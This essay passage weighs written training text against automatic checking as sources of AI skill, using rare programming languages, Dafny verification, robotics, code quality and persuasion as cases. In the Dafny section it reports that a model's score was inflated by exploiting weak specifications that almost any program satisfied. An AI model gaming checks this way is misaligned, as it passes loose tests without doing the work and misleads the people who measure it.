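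Less common programming languages come closer to a controlled comparison, because the computer and the checks are similar and mainly the amount of text changes. *Agnostics* (2025) reports that models are very good at Python and JavaScript but far more limited in languages such as Fortran and Julia. Its reinforcement learning method needs only a way to run a program and judge the output, so it works for almost any language without a large collection of good examples. The gap between languages shows that written material matters even when checking is easy. But the missing text is mostly code, explanations and discussion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of records of what happened when somebody ran the code.

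Checks are of little use until a model succeeds occasionally. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes models that make so many syntax errors in a rare language that they almost never receive a positive score. The problem is easy to calculate for a common method that compares several attempts at the same task and learns only when their scores differ. If a model succeeds with probability s and makes n attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is

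1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% for a model that succeeds half the time and 57% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it is 0.8%, so almost all of the computing power is wasted. Text can help a lot here by raising a model's initial success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows another limit: a precise check helps only when the requirements are well written and the model can sometimes solve the problems. The researchers trained a model to write Dafny, a language in which a programmer states what a program must do and an automatic verifier proves whether it does. Data for such languages are scarce, but the verifier is strict. The model soon scored 53.9% on new problems, partly because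 some of the stated requirements were so weak that almost any program would satisfy them. After the researchers removed these loopholes, training became much harder and the score ended at 9.7%. On a hard subset, a model that could read the verifier's messages and try up to four times reached 31.1%.

Walking robots are a more extreme case. A four-legged robot could not learn how to move its motors by reading, yet *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites research in which one learned to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes, using thousands of simulated copies. That system was not a language model, but it shows that written records matter little when it is easy to practice and to measure success.

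Controlling a robot arm is harder to simulate and far less well recorded than programming. Yet *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed systems trained specifically to control robots on many benchmarks, without extra training for those tasks. General knowledge and reasoning can apparently make up for many missing records. But these tests often pause the environment while the model computes. On one benchmark, the robot's movements took between 8 and 76 seconds, while the model's computation averaged 55 minutes.

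### Plentiful records, difficult checks

METR's comparison provides little evidence about fields where success is hard to check. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models' performance on them through reinforcement learning.

Code quality is a better case. Programmers have written a lot about what makes code clear, well documented and easy to maintain, but no automatic test captures all of it. That may be why, in METR's research, the same agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. This supports the feedback explanation, since the agents' training text is the same in both cases, although judging the whole work is also a stricter standard than passing tests.

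Persuasion fits this pattern less well. Replies are plentiful but lasting changes of mind are slow and expensive to measure, yet AI persuades better than experts in short text conversations. If automatic checks were all that mattered, models should be much worse at persuasion than at programming. Either ordinary text teaches them a good deal about audiences, or their persuasiveness comes from training for approval, broad knowledge and speed.
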